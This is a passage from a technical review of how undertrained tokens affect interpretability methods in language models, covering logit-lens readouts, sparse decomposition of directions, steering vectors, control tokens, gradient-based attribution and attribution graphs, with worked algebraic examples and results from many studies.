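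Vectors for the other tasks were not readable. One task gave the model distances and directions between cities and "City 12345", which was Tokyo. The top tokens of the Tokyo vector included "teger", "URI", "engender" and "arrer", even though the vector helped the model identify the city.

The scores suggest that the Tokyo list is mostly due to chance. Wang and colleagues describe the scores as cosines in one place and as logits in another. If they are cosines, a random direction in the model's 3,840 dimensions would have a best match of about 0.074 among some 262,000 unrelated rows, and a tenth-best match of about 0.064. The Tokyo scores run from 0.072 to 0.059. The safety scores are only slightly higher, from 0.08 to 0.07, so an unrelated word like "clarinet" is unsurprising. But chance would not produce so many words about caution and reduction in the safety list.

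The tasks also differed in where the vectors acted. The safety vector came from layer 22 and acted just before the answer, where directly promoting a word is useful. The Tokyo vector came from layer 15 and acted on the code name, and later layers still had to turn it into an answer. This difference may affect readability more than the subject of the task does.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studies 33 models, each trained on a single narrow subject. It averages the change in a middle layer's activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts. It then interprets the average with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a short prompt and records what the model predicts next. The results were often readable. For a model trained to love cats, the Patchscope list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".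 An AI agent given the readings and examples of steered text was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models.

Patchscope should be less vulnerable to undertrained tokens than a direct readout, because the remaining layers turn the vector into an ordinary prediction, and training makes nonsense unlikely in those. The study did not test this, and its models are also favourable cases for reading the trace that fine-tuning leaves, since mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of that trace.

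The clearest published example of an untrained token in a label comes from *SV-Detect* (Vishnyakov and Gaintseva, 2026), a detector of AI-written text built from directions that separate it from human writing at each layer of a model. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva interpreted each direction with the logit lens, taking the top tokens as typical of AI and the bottom tokens as typical of people. Lists from single layers included fragments such as "astical", "ermanent" and "ebted". They warn that single-layer readings are noisy and that a token found at only one layer is probably an artefact.

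As a remedy, they pooled the top eight tokens from each layer in the last third of the network, across several datasets, for each of four models. "Endeavors", "utilization" and "utilizing" appeared on the AI side for all four, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But the pooled list for the chat version of Gemma 3 1B still contained placeholder number 2157, a reserved token with no meaning in ordinary text, and the list for the base version began with the end-of-text marker.

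Pooling removes chance effects that differ from layer to layer, but not a bias that affects every layer the same way, which the common direction or an unusually long row could cause. Before comparing models, Vishnyakov and Gaintseva also dropped tokens in which fewer than half the characters were English letters. That filter removes many possible undertrained tokens, but the placeholder passes because exactly half the characters in its written form are letters.

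The human side of the GPT-Neo list may contain a related error. Five of its ten tokens are "bolst", "lawy", "anecd", "nostalg" and "athlet", which look like fragments that the tokenizer normally merges into longer words. If the constant in GPT-Neo's final normalisation lowers the logits of rare tokens, as GPT-2's does, it could put these fragments at the bottom of the list for any direction. Listing the tokens for $-v$ as well as $v$ would test this. Tokens that belong to the human side should move to the top, while tokens lowered by the constant should stay near the bottom.

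### Writing a direction as a sum of token vectors

A ranked list scores each token separately, so it often repeats one idea in several spellings. Sparse decomposition instead looks for a few output embeddings that add up to the direction:

$$v\approx\sum_{i\in R}c_i u_i\qquad\text{with at most } k \text{ tokens in } R$$

A simple procedure picks the row with the highest cosine to $v$, subtracts $v$'s projection onto that row, and repeats the search on what remains. This avoids listing " bug", "Bug" and " bugs" in succession, because subtracting one removes much of the others.

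The choice becomes arbitrary when rows are nearly parallel. Take $a=(1,\,0.05)$, $b=(1,\,-0.05)$ and $v=(2,\,0)$. The sum $a+b$ reproduces $v$ exactly, but $2a$ and $2b$ each miss by only 0.1. If the method may use just one token, $a$ and $b$ fit equally well, and any noise determines which one it picks. With two tokens, it can also fit directions that resemble neither. For example, $(0,\,1)$ equals $10a-10b$, so the method can label this direction with two tokens whose rows are almost at right angles to it, using large coefficients that mostly cancel.

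Undertrained tokens are especially likely to cause this problem. If $v$ has a component along their common direction, thousands of rows may supply it about equally well. The method picks one, perhaps a username, which looks to the reader like a specific concept. Subtracting the average row first removes what all rows share, but not a direction that only the undertrained rows share.

Near-parallel rows are common among ordinary words too. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) subtracted the row for " insect" from the row for " bug" in Qwen3.5-2B and looked for the other rows closest to the result. The top matches were " Bug", "bug", "Bug" and " bugs". Words for the software meaning, such as "debug" and "glitch", had about half the cosine similarity of the top matches. For " bug" minus " error", all of the top 30 matches were variants or translations of the two words.

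### Splitting a logit into shared parts

Sparse Readout Prism avoids choosing among near-identical tokens by learning its own directions. He and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding matrix, not on the model's internal states. It expresses each row as the average row $\mu$, a combination of at most 256 features, and a remainder $r_i$. Multiplying by a state $s$ splits the token's logit the same way:

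$$u_i\cdot s=\mu\cdot s+\sum_j z_{ij}\,(d_j\cdot s)+r_i\cdot s$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the amount of feature $j$ in the row for token $i$. The parts add up to the exact logit because the remainder covers whatever the features miss. The term for the average row cancels in the difference between two tokens' logits.

For the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens on Qwen3.5-2B scores " bug" 20.37 above " insect". The features account for 20.43 of this difference and the remainder for −0.06. The largest contributions come from features whose top tokens concern software defects, which the score for " bug" alone could not show. A typical score in this model needs 76 features to cover 80% of the total contributions, so the full explanation is less compact than this example suggests.

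He and colleagues tested the method on 8,009 logit differences from six models. They counted a reconstruction as successful if the features alone gave the right token the higher logit and missed the difference by less than half its size. The success rate was 72–81%, compared with 58–67% for the best simpler method in each model. In most models, the best simpler method was a weighted combination of the 128 nearest token rows. The method's success rate rose with the size of the difference, from 23% for near ties to 97% for the largest differences.

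The researchers could also identify a word's intended meaning in new sentences from the eight most informative features for each meaning. Their accuracy was 80–92% in three models, compared with about 41% when they shuffled the training labels. Using the complete final state raised accuracy to 92–97%, so the features make much of this information easier to inspect but don't add any.

The language of the top token in a readout is weak evidence for the language a model works in, because it can depend on the text used to fit the lens. He and colleagues fitted one Jacobian lens on English text and another on Chinese text, then applied both to the same states. On Ministral-3-8B, the top tokens differed for 64–100% of prompts, depending on the layer, but for only 1–10% when both lenses were fitted on the same language. For one Chinese question about the capital of the UK, the English lens gave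 "London" in Qwen3.5-9B and the Chinese lens gave the Chinese word for it. The same feature contributed most to both scores.

How often the two lenses share their main feature depends on the layer and the type of lens. An early summary of *Sparse Readout Prism* reported a match on 77 of 80 prompts, but the full paper reports rates from 11% to 81% for pairs of lenses fitted on different languages. Where English and Chinese Jacobian lenses gave different top tokens, the main feature matched in 44% of cases in Qwen and about 60% in Ministral.

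The learned features are also partly arbitrary. When He and colleagues retrained the dictionary with different random seeds, the best-matching directions had cosines of only 0.31–0.34 at the larger dictionary size. Groups of tokens were more stable. A new dictionary recovered 72–75% of the tokens that two earlier dictionaries had both linked to the same side of a comparison, while a nearest-neighbour method recovered 43–49%.

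The method does not correct for undertrained tokens. It scales every centred row to length 1 before training, which stops long rows from dominating the dictionary, but it restores the original lengths when it explains a logit. A nonsense token with a long row therefore keeps its high logit. One or a few dictionary features might capture the direction that undertrained tokens share, which would make that direction's contribution easy to recognise in the breakdown of a suspicious logit. He and colleagues do not report looking for such features.

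A reconstruction can fit the rows well on average and still contain serious errors. He and colleagues replaced the output matrix of Gemma-4-E2B with its reconstruction. Doubling both the dictionary size and the feature limit raised the explained variance of the rows from 71% to 83%, but the share of states that kept the same top token fell from 62% to 33%. One overestimated row is enough to displace the right token. Undertrained rows could be responsible if the reconstruction lost part of what normally keeps their logits low, but the paper does not identify the tokens that took over. The model card for *Sparse Readout Prism* advises against interpreting the features of any score unless that score is reconstructed accurately, however well the dictionary fits the whole matrix.

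## How undertrained vectors affect steering

Whether an undertrained token can distort a steering experiment depends mainly on how the researcher built the steering vector.

Some researchers build the vector from a single token. At the end of the model they can use the token's output embedding directly, and for an earlier layer they can carry the embedding back with the Jacobian lens. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics* (2026), the result is the token's writing vector:

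$$w_t = J^\top(\Gamma u_t)$$

To a linear approximation, adding a vector along $w_t$ raises the token's logit more, on average, than adding any other vector of the same length. Since $u_t$ is a factor in the formula for $w_t$, any defect in the output embedding carries over to the steering vector.

Other researchers collect two sets of prompts, average the model's states over each set, and subtract:

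$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} h(y_j)$$

The steering vector $v$ is computed without output embeddings, so an undertrained token can alter it only through its input embedding, when it occurs in the prompts. The token can still affect the output, because the model scores its whole vocabulary after $v$ is added to the activations.

### Scaling up a short vector

Researchers often scale token vectors to length 1 so that every push has the same size. This multiplies a vector of length 0.02 by 50. Suppose random starting values and stray updates have left noise of length 0.01 in an output embedding. The noise is 1% of the length of an embedding of length 1, but half the length of an embedding of length 0.02, where scaling increases it to 0.5. If the token never appeared in training, the scaled vector may contain little except noise.

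Scaling also fails to restore the vector's effect on its own token. For an addition of length $\alpha$ along $w_t$, the token's logit changes by about

$$\Delta z_t \approx \frac{\alpha\,\|w_t\|}{r}$$

where $r$ is the scale that the final normalisation divides by. Shrinking $u_t$ by a factor of 50 shrinks $w_t$ by the same factor, so the logit rises only a fiftieth as much. The state still moves by the full $\alpha$, in a direction that is close to arbitrary. Without scaling, the push itself is 50 times too small and hardly does anything.

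The factor of 50 is an illustration, and few output embeddings are likely to be short enough to produce it. Most of those Liu and colleagues sampled had norms at least 0.3 times the median, which limits the extra magnification to a factor of about 3.3. Input embeddings can be far shorter, but these steering vectors don't use them.

### Swapping two nearly parallel concepts

The experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* often swap two concepts inside the model. For example, given a prompt about how many legs the web-spinning animal has, swapping "spider" and "ant" changes the model's answer from 8 to 6.

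To do this, Gurnee and colleagues put the Jacobian-lens vectors of the two tokens side by side in a matrix $V=[v_s\;v_t]$. The pseudoinverse $V^\dagger$ gives the amounts of the two vectors that best reproduce the state, $c=V^\dagger h$. They swap the two amounts and add the resulting change to the state. If both vectors have length 1 and their cosine is $r$ (no longer the normalisation scale), the amounts are

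$$c_s=\frac{v_s\cdot h-r\,(v_t\cdot h)}{1-r^2}\qquad\qquad c_t=\frac{v_t\cdot h-r\,(v_s\cdot h)}{1-r^2}$$

The denominator approaches zero as the vectors become parallel. With $r=0.98$ and dot products of 3.0 and 2.9, the amounts are about 4.0 and −1.0. If the second dot product rises to 3.0, both amounts become about 1.5. The smallest change to the state that does this has length 0.5, but it changes each amount by about 2.5.

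In general, if the state contains random noise of equal size in every direction, the noise in each amount is $1/\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times as large.

| Cosine between the vectors | Noise in each amount, relative to noise in the state | Length of $v_s-v_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.41 |
| 0.88 | 2.1 | 0.49 |
| 0.98 | 5.0 | 0.20 |
| 0.999 | 22 | 0.045 |

Miyashita found an average cosine similarity of 0.88 among the output embeddings in Gemma's long-s cluster, which may consist largely of undertrained tokens. The corresponding Jacobian-lens vectors could be more or less parallel than these embeddings.

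Noisy amounts don't necessarily make a noisy swap. For two vectors of equal length, a full exchange simplifies to

$$h' = h-2(\hat d\cdot h)\,\hat d\qquad\qquad \hat d=\frac{v_s-v_t}{\|v_s-v_t\|}$$

This reflects the state along the difference between the two vectors, and the growing noise cancels. The factor of 5 still matters when a researcher changes only one of the two amounts, or reads one as a measure of how active a concept is.

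Undertrained tokens are also poor swap partners because subtracting their vectors removes the direction they share and leaves their individual parts, which are mostly leftovers from training. If two unit vectors have a cosine of 0.98, their difference has length 0.2, and the formula rescales it to length 1. The swap therefore changes the state along a direction that may have little to do with either token.

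The swap also causes errors when the two vectors have very different lengths. Suppose they are at right angles and have lengths of 1 and 0.02. If the state has a component of 0.1 along the short vector, that vector's coefficient is 0.1 / 0.02 = 5. The swap gives this coefficient to the long vector, so a possibly random component of size 0.1 becomes one of size 5. Scaling both vectors to length 1 first avoids this, but it magnifies the noise in the short vector.

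These effects follow from the algebra, but they are unlikely to appear in the published swaps. Gurnee and colleagues chose each replacement from the same category as the original, such as another country or animal. On 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step, the swap produced the expected answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swaps can also fail between well-trained tokens. In another experiment, they succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of 48 with number words. The main predictor of success was how closely the original state aligned with the vector for the concept being replaced, and this alignment was weakest for number words. Doubling the swap strength raised successes across all categories from 76 to 101 out of 192. Well-trained tokens can also have near-parallel vectors. In roughly the first third of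 the model, the Jacobian-lens vectors for the whole vocabulary lie mostly in a small subspace.

### Pushing along the frequency direction

A steering vector can raise the logits of many undertrained tokens at once, even if it wasn't derived from any of them. This happens when the vector points towards the rare-token end of the frequency direction.

In an informal experiment on GPT-2 small, the experimenter added multiples of this direction, which runs from rare to common tokens, to the model's final state, just before it scores its vocabulary. The original top token was " Paris". A large push towards the rare end changed it to " Cologne", while pushes towards the common end changed it to " London" and then " New". At the extremes, the top token was always the rarest or most common by this measure. Changing the top token took much larger pushes along this direction than along unrelated ones,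 and the experimenter concluded that the model is relatively insensitive to token frequency.

The experiment can't support that conclusion, because no layers remain to use the added direction. The size of the steering vector needed depends on how far apart the tokens' output embeddings lie along the direction and on the gaps between their logits. Adding the direction in a middle layer would better test whether the model uses it.

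In 2024, Cho and colleagues edited output embeddings instead of the hidden state. They tried to multiply or divide the average probability of each of ten randomly chosen tokens by up to 20. On text from a different source, the actual change typically differed from the intended one by a factor of about 1.2 in GPT-2, 1.9 in GPT-2 XL and 1.1 in GPT-J. In GPT-2, edits along a random direction were no more accurate than making no edit, and two example texts were enough to find a usable direction.

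These results provide little evidence about undertrained tokens. Land and Bartolo confirmed 67 of them in GPT-2 XL, so a random sample of ten tokens has only about a 1.3% chance of including at least one. A twentyfold increase in such a token's probability might also make no visible difference, because it would, for example, raise one in a billion to one in 50 million.

### Which concepts can be steered

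*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) used the logit lens to predict whether a steering vector built from prompts would work. For each concept and layer, Billa calculated the share of prompts for which the lens ranked the correct next token first ("Europe" or "Asia" for the concept of continents). Billa then subtracted the average state for one answer from the average for the other, added the difference to new prompts, and measured how much the target word's probability rose.

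Across 23 or 24 concepts in each of five models, the rank correlation between a concept's best lens score and its largest rise in probability was 0.86 to 0.91. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that score near zero and hardly respond to steering. Among concepts that scored above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, but 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three models.

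None of the concepts used rare tokens. The answers were pairs such as "he" and "she" or "hot" and "cold", and a separate set used digits, countries, days and similar words. Billa left "mammal" and "inedible" out of the Pythia tests because Pythia's tokenizer splits them. The design almost rules out undertrained tokens, because each answer has to be the natural next token after an ordinary prompt.

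Undertrained tokens could still lower the score, because a nonsense token at the top of the logit lens counts as an error even if the correct word comes second. Billa notes that frequency biases in the output embeddings can also produce stray scores of 1–3%, and therefore requires 10% before counting a concept as readable at a layer.

One exception shows why the vector itself also needs checking. In Gemma-2-2B, the concept of odd and even numbers had a moderate lens score of 0.27, but steering had almost no effect. When Billa read the steering vector through the output embeddings, more than 13,000 tokens ranked above "odd".

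### Vectors built from ordinary prompts

Undertrained tokens probably matter less when the steering vector comes from ordinary prompts. Such prompts seldom contain them, and averaging over many prompts reduces the effect of any that do. One prompt with an undertrained token has 1% of the weight in an average of 100 prompts, but a third of the weight in an average of three.

In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much vectors of this kind depend on output embeddings. They averaged the states from two or three requests for each of 15 software tools, then added the difference between two tools' averages to make a model call the second tool instead of the first. At the last layer, this worked for 56–78% of the 210 ordered pairs, depending on the model. Random vectors of the same length switched the tool for at most three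 pairs at any tested layer.

A steering vector might switch a model to a new tool merely by raising the logit of that tool's name. To test this, Wu and colleagues removed the parts of the vector that lay along the output embeddings of the 15 tool names and scaled the rest back to the original length. At the best middle layers of three models, 92–100% of the switches remained. At the last layer, at most two of the 210 tool pairs switched. The vectors' effect therefore depended almost entirely on these output embeddings at the last layer, but hardly at all at the middle layers. This is indirect evidence about undertrained tokens, because the experiment removed only the directions for tool names.

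Some caution is needed, because a small component made of token vectors can have a large effect. Gurnee and colleagues also built concept vectors from prompts and split each one into a combination of 16 Jacobian-lens vectors and a remainder. The combination accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance. When they scaled both parts to the same size and used them in swaps, the combination put the intended word among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. This is compatible with the tool experiment, which removed directions built from the output embeddings themselves, whereas the Jacobian lens carries those embeddings back to a middle layer.

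*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) describes a failure caused by one ordinary token. A steering vector for producing analogies pointed partly along the output embedding of "Imagine", and at strengths above 2, the model often repeated that word endlessly. Removing the problematic token directions from the vector reduced this failure by 75–92% and shortened the vector by only 1–5%. By Pythagoras' theorem, the removed part was 14–31% as long as the original vector. At the normal strengths of 0.5 to 1, the vector performed about equally well with or without those directions.

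An undertrained token could become the top prediction in the same way. In the earlier example, " tea" started with a logit of 12 and " xqz" with −8, and adding the vector once raised them by 1 and 3. At ten times that strength, both logits reach 22, and at any higher strength " xqz" has the higher logit. This calculation treats the last layer as linear, but it explains why a vector can work well at moderate strength and produce nonsense at high strength.

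Much of steering's unreliability has causes other than undertrained vectors. Da Silva and colleagues tested three steering methods on up to 36 models and found large differences between models even after tuning. One method, DoLa, compares the final prediction with a logit-lens prediction from an earlier layer. On a test of truthful answers, it raised accuracy in two of ten models, left it unchanged in five and lowered it in three. Results for the other two methods, which do use vectors, also varied widely on tasks such as antonyms, capital cities and translation. Undertrained tokens probably don't explain failures on such common words.

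Billa found that in 30–90% of the failures, depending on the concept, the model's state pointed away from the target concept, which suggests that the model did not represent the concept for that prompt. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) looks for geometric predictors of unreliable steering.

### Choosing control tokens

To show that an effect depends on a particular concept, researchers repeat the experiment with a control vector. Choosing the control token at random from the whole vocabulary can bias the comparison, because the control may have too little effect or too much. An unscaled near-zero vector does almost nothing, so the tested concept looks unusually powerful. If the control vector lies along the common direction, it may disturb many predictions at once and make the tested concept look unusually precise. Several controls that share this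 direction provide little more evidence than one.

If 1% of the vocabulary is undertrained, a set of 100 random control tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one undertrained token. One such token will barely change the average effect, but it could easily produce the largest effect in the set.

Random tokens are appropriate for some questions, such as whether a steering vector can store a sequence without relying on the model's knowledge of language. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) tested this by training vectors to make a model reproduce entire sequences of uniformly random tokens. Recovery was nearly perfect for up to 28 tokens, though ordinary text was easier. If 0.1–1% of the vocabulary is undertrained, 3–25% of random 28-token sequences contain at least one undertrained token. Excluding undertrained tokens would make the storage test easier.

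For testing a claim about a concept, the vector for a well-trained word from the same category is a better control than a random vector. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to name something other than the concept a sentence implied, such as a country other than France. Removing the implied concept's vector at 38–54% of the model's depth made the model name the forbidden concept about five times as often. Suppressing another concept in the same category by an equal amount had a much smaller effect. A random vector of the same length would have shown only that the size of the change didn't explain the result by itself.

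The control word should also be about as common as the tested word. Otherwise, in an experiment that measures changes in rank, the more common word could score better just because it is more common. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found this problem with lens scores.

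## How undertrained vectors affect attribution and attribution graphs

An undertrained token can distort attribution as well as steering. It can receive too little credit for an output because its input embedding is short, or because its effects inside the model match none of the features the method uses. Most of the effects below are derived from algebra rather than experiments, because researchers have hardly tested attribution on undertrained tokens.

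### Gradient times input

The simplest attribution method multiplies each token's input embedding $e$ by the gradient of the chosen logit $z$:

$$\text{credit}(e)=e\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial e}=\|e\|\,\Big\|\frac{\partial z}{\partial e}\Big\|\cos\varphi$$

Here $\varphi$ is the angle between the embedding and the gradient. The product is also the rate at which the logit changes as the embedding gets longer, so a credit of 2 means that making the embedding 1% longer would raise the logit by about 0.02.

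Gradient times input gives a near-zero embedding almost no credit, because making the embedding 1% longer barely changes the output. The normalisation before the first attention layer enlarges short vectors, but the constant in its denominator limits how much. If that constant is $10^{-5}$, a common choice, the enlargement is at most about 316-fold. The near-zero rows in OLMoE-1B-7B have norms of about $3\times10^{-12}$, so even the normalised vectors would be no longer than about $10^{-9}$. The model therefore gets almost no signal from the token. This can ruin its answer, but gradient times input would attribute almost none of the error to that token.

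Suppose a toy model needs both words of a two-word prompt to answer, and its logit for the right answer is $z=10ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are the lengths of the two input embeddings. Embeddings of ordinary words have length 1, and the embedding of " xqz" has length 0.01. Replacing " hot tea" with " hot xqz" therefore lowers the logit from 10 to 0.1. Gradient times input gives " hot" and " xqz" a credit of 0.1 each, so it doesn't show that " xqz" caused the drop.

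### What integrated gradients compares with

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, compares the prompt with a baseline input. It moves each embedding in a straight line from its baseline value $e'$ to its actual value $e$ and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\text{credit}(e)=(e-e')\cdot\int_0^1\frac{\partial z}{\partial e}\bigg|_{\,e'+t(e-e')}\,dt$$

All the embeddings move together, and their credits add up to the difference between the prompt's logit and the baseline's logit, so the choice of baseline determines what the credits explain.

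| Method and baseline for " hot xqz" | Credit for " hot" | Credit for " xqz" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Integrated gradients from zero vectors | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients from " hot tea" | 0 | −9.9 |

Researchers often use zero vectors as the baseline to represent the absence of a word. But in a model such as OLMoE, a zero vector is nearly identical to the input embedding of an untrained token. Attribution then compares two inputs that both make the model malfunction, and the credits for " hot xqz" add up to only 0.1. With " hot tea" as the baseline, attribution assigns the whole loss to the correct token.

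A padding token fills unused space when a program processes texts of different lengths together. Models usually ignore padding during training, so the token's input embedding may be untrained. In a tied model, that embedding can have an ordinary length and point along the common direction, which makes it a poor representation of absence too.

A baseline that disrupts the model can also distort the credits for ordinary prompts. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 10 for the prompt and would have a logit of 2 for a neutral prompt, but the zero baseline disrupts the model and gives −6. The credits then add up to 16 instead of 8, and half of the total comes from the disruption.

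*Attribution Patching* describes a related method that avoids artificial baselines. The method runs the model on a clean prompt and a corrupted one, then multiplies the gradient from the corrupted run by the difference between the two runs' activations. With " hot tea" as the clean prompt and " hot xqz" as the corrupted one, it assigns a credit of 9.9 to restoring the second word. This result is exact because the toy logit is linear in $b$. In a real model it would be an approximation, probably a rough one if the undertrained token changes the state a lot.

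### Direct logit attribution and the average token

Direct logit attribution works at the other end of the model, where it splits the final state into the input embedding and the layers' additions to it. For one of those parts, $x_c$, the direct contribution to the logit of token $i$ is

$$D_i=\frac{1}{r}\,u_i\cdot\Gamma x_c\qquad\text{or, after centring,}\qquad \bar D_i=\frac{1}{r}\,(u_i-\bar u)\cdot\Gamma x_c$$

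where $r$ is again the normalisation scale, $\Gamma$ the learned gains and $\bar u$ the average output embedding over the vocabulary. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, derives the uncentred form for an attention head, leaving out the normalisation for simplicity. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use output embeddings with the average subtracted. Centring removes any contribution that raises every logit equally.

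If the token being explained is undertrained, the length of its output embedding multiplies every component's uncentred credit. Undertrained tokens also slightly affect every other token's centred credit through $\bar u$. Suppose a component lowers the logits of undertrained tokens by 10 and doesn't change the others. If 1–2% of the vocabulary is undertrained, the average logit falls by 0.1 to 0.2, and every token's centred credit rises by the same amount.

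Tokens that are rare but not undertrained affect the vocabulary average more than undertrained tokens do, because there are many more of them. Suppose a component adds 1 to a token's logit for every tenfold increase in its frequency, and that frequency is inversely proportional to rank, as is roughly true for words. In a vocabulary of 50,000, the component's average effect over all tokens equals its effect on about the 18,000th most common token. Its average effect over running text equals its effect on about the 170th, which is 2.0 higher. If undertrained tokens make up 1–2% of the vocabulary and are 100,000 times less frequent than the rest, they lower the first average by only another 0.05 to 0.1. A typical word in a text therefore gets a centred credit of about 2 from a component that only favours common words, and very little of it is due to undertrained tokens.

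Weighting the average by probability avoids most of this. For a small change in the logits, the change in the logarithm of a token's probability is

$$\Delta\log p_i\approx\Delta z_i-\sum_j p_j\,\Delta z_j$$

Rare and undertrained tokens contribute little to this average because the model gives them tiny probabilities. Another option is to explain the difference between two tokens' logits, since any average subtracted from both cancels. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* supports this.

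Direct attribution also misses anything a component does by influencing later layers. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", Qwen-3 models need to produce "an" before "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen found features for the planned word, and multiplying those features' activations by five in cases where the models had wrongly chosen "a" greatly improved the results. When they froze all the other features, leaving only the direct effect, the same change did harm as often as it helped.

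### Neurons that change confidence or favour rare tokens

Some neurons change the probability of every token while receiving almost no direct credit. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how these entropy neurons work in models such as GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 7B. The output matrix of GPT-2 small maps about a dozen of the 768 directions in the final state to almost zero. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into those directions, which barely changes the dot products with the output embeddings. But the added length makes the final normalisation shrink the rest of the state.

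For example, take the state (7, 1, 0) and suppose every output embedding has a zero in the third coordinate. A neuron that adds 7 to that coordinate has a direct contribution of zero to every logit. But the length of the state rises from 7.07 to 9.95, so all the logits shrink by 29%. If an undertrained token's logit was 20 below the top token's, it is now about 14.2 below. Its odds against the top token have risen about 320-fold, though they are still less than one in a million.

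Stolfo and colleagues measured how much of a neuron's effect passes through the normalisation scale. They fixed the neuron's activation at its average and recorded the change in loss, once with the scale free to adjust and once with it held fixed. The two results were similar for 100 randomly chosen neurons but differed substantially for six entropy neurons. In some cases, the direct effect, measured with the scale fixed, was only a small fraction of the total. When GPT-2 small processes a repeated passage, holding one of these entropy neurons at its earlier average reduces the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%, so the model becomes much more confident.

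They also found token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. Direct attribution detects these effects, but the credit it assigns for one token doesn't show that the neuron has shifted logits across the whole vocabulary. One such neuron in Pythia 410M promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones. The model otherwise predicts common tokens too often, so this moves its predictions closer to the actual token frequencies. A neuron like this should also raise the logits of undertrained tokens if their output embeddings lie at the far end of the frequency direction.

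*No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) looked for neurons that matter specifically for rare tokens. The study fixed each neuron in the last feed-forward block of GPT-2 XL and Pythia models at its average value and ranked the neurons by how much this changed the loss. For common tokens, the effect fell with rank along a power-law curve. For rare tokens, the top 15 to 20 neurons had larger effects than the fitted curve predicted. These neurons did not form clusters, and attention patterns for rare and common tokens were similar, with a correlation of 0.89.

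This is weak evidence about undertrained tokens. In the main analysis, "rare" means the less frequent half of 25,088 tokens sampled from ordinary web text, while the appendix defines it as fewer than 100 occurrences in OpenWebText. Some of the extra neurons may also be entropy neurons. Stolfo and colleagues found that a strong entropy neuron prevents the loss from spiking when the model is confidently wrong. If models are wrong more often about rare tokens, such neurons would rank highly for them without representing any rare token. Liu did not compare the extra neurons with entropy neurons.

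### How an attribution graph is built

Attribution graphs trace the intermediate steps as well as the direct contributions. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the version that most later work builds on. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's feed-forward blocks using features that are mostly inactive. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's feed-forward block and all later ones:

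$$a^\ell=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell)\qquad\qquad \hat y^\ell=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ the feature activations and $\hat y^\ell$ the imitation of the block's true output $y^\ell$. JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero. The graph for one prompt then has four types of node:

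| Node | What it represents | Vector used for its edges |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | A token in the prompt | Its input embedding |
| Feature | An active feature at one text position | Its decoder vectors, times its activation, for outgoing edges; its encoder vector for incoming ones |
| Error | The part of a feed-forward output that the features miss | $y^\ell-\hat y^\ell$ |
| Output | A likely next token | Its output embedding, usually centred |

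To calculate the edges, Ameisen and colleagues keep the attention patterns and the normalisation scales at the values they had on the prompt. Everything between two features is then linear. If $v_s$ is the vector that the source writes, $v_t$ the vector that the target reads with, and $J$ the combined effect of all the linear paths between them, the edge weight is

$$A_{s\to t}=v_s^\top J\,v_t$$

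For a source that writes to several layers, the edge is a sum of such terms. A feature's input before the threshold equals the sum of all its incoming edges. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced backwards stops at an error node.

Error nodes are common even for ordinary text. In the graph for a sentence about telephone interviews with patent examiners, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt's tokens, and the remaining 39% came from error nodes. With per-layer transcoders, which imitate each block separately, only 37% could be traced back to the tokens.

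### An undertrained token in the graph

An undertrained token can first lose credit at its embedding node. Keeping the normalisation scales fixed partly prevents this for short embeddings. The first attention layer divides the embedding by its own length, so an embedding of length 0.05 can pass as much through that layer as one of length 1. Gradient times input gives no credit for the same path, because stretching the embedding doesn't change the normalised vector. But the copy of the embedding that stays in the residual stream is still 20 times shorter, so its edges are 20 times weaker. If the embedding is near zero, all its edges practically vanish. An earlier method, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), also treats the normalisation as a fixed scaling factor and token embeddings as the starting points of the computation.

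Those missing edges are correct, since the embedding contributes nothing. The problem is that the graph also leaves out features that an ordinary word would have activated, because by default it includes only active features. Ameisen and colleagues describe this as a general limitation. They suggest comparing two prompts and examining the features active in at least one of them. For an undertrained token, the second prompt could have a well-trained word in the same place.

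Even when an undertrained token has an embedding of ordinary length, the transcoder may not have learned any feature for it. At the first layer, the residual stream contains little more than the identity of the current token, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Many early features therefore respond to one token or a few related ones. Ameisen and colleagues trained their largest transcoders on about 3 billion tokens for an 18-layer research model and 16 billion for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A token that appears once in 10 billion would occur on average 0.3 times in the first set and 1.6 times in the second, too rarely for the transcoder to learn a feature for it.

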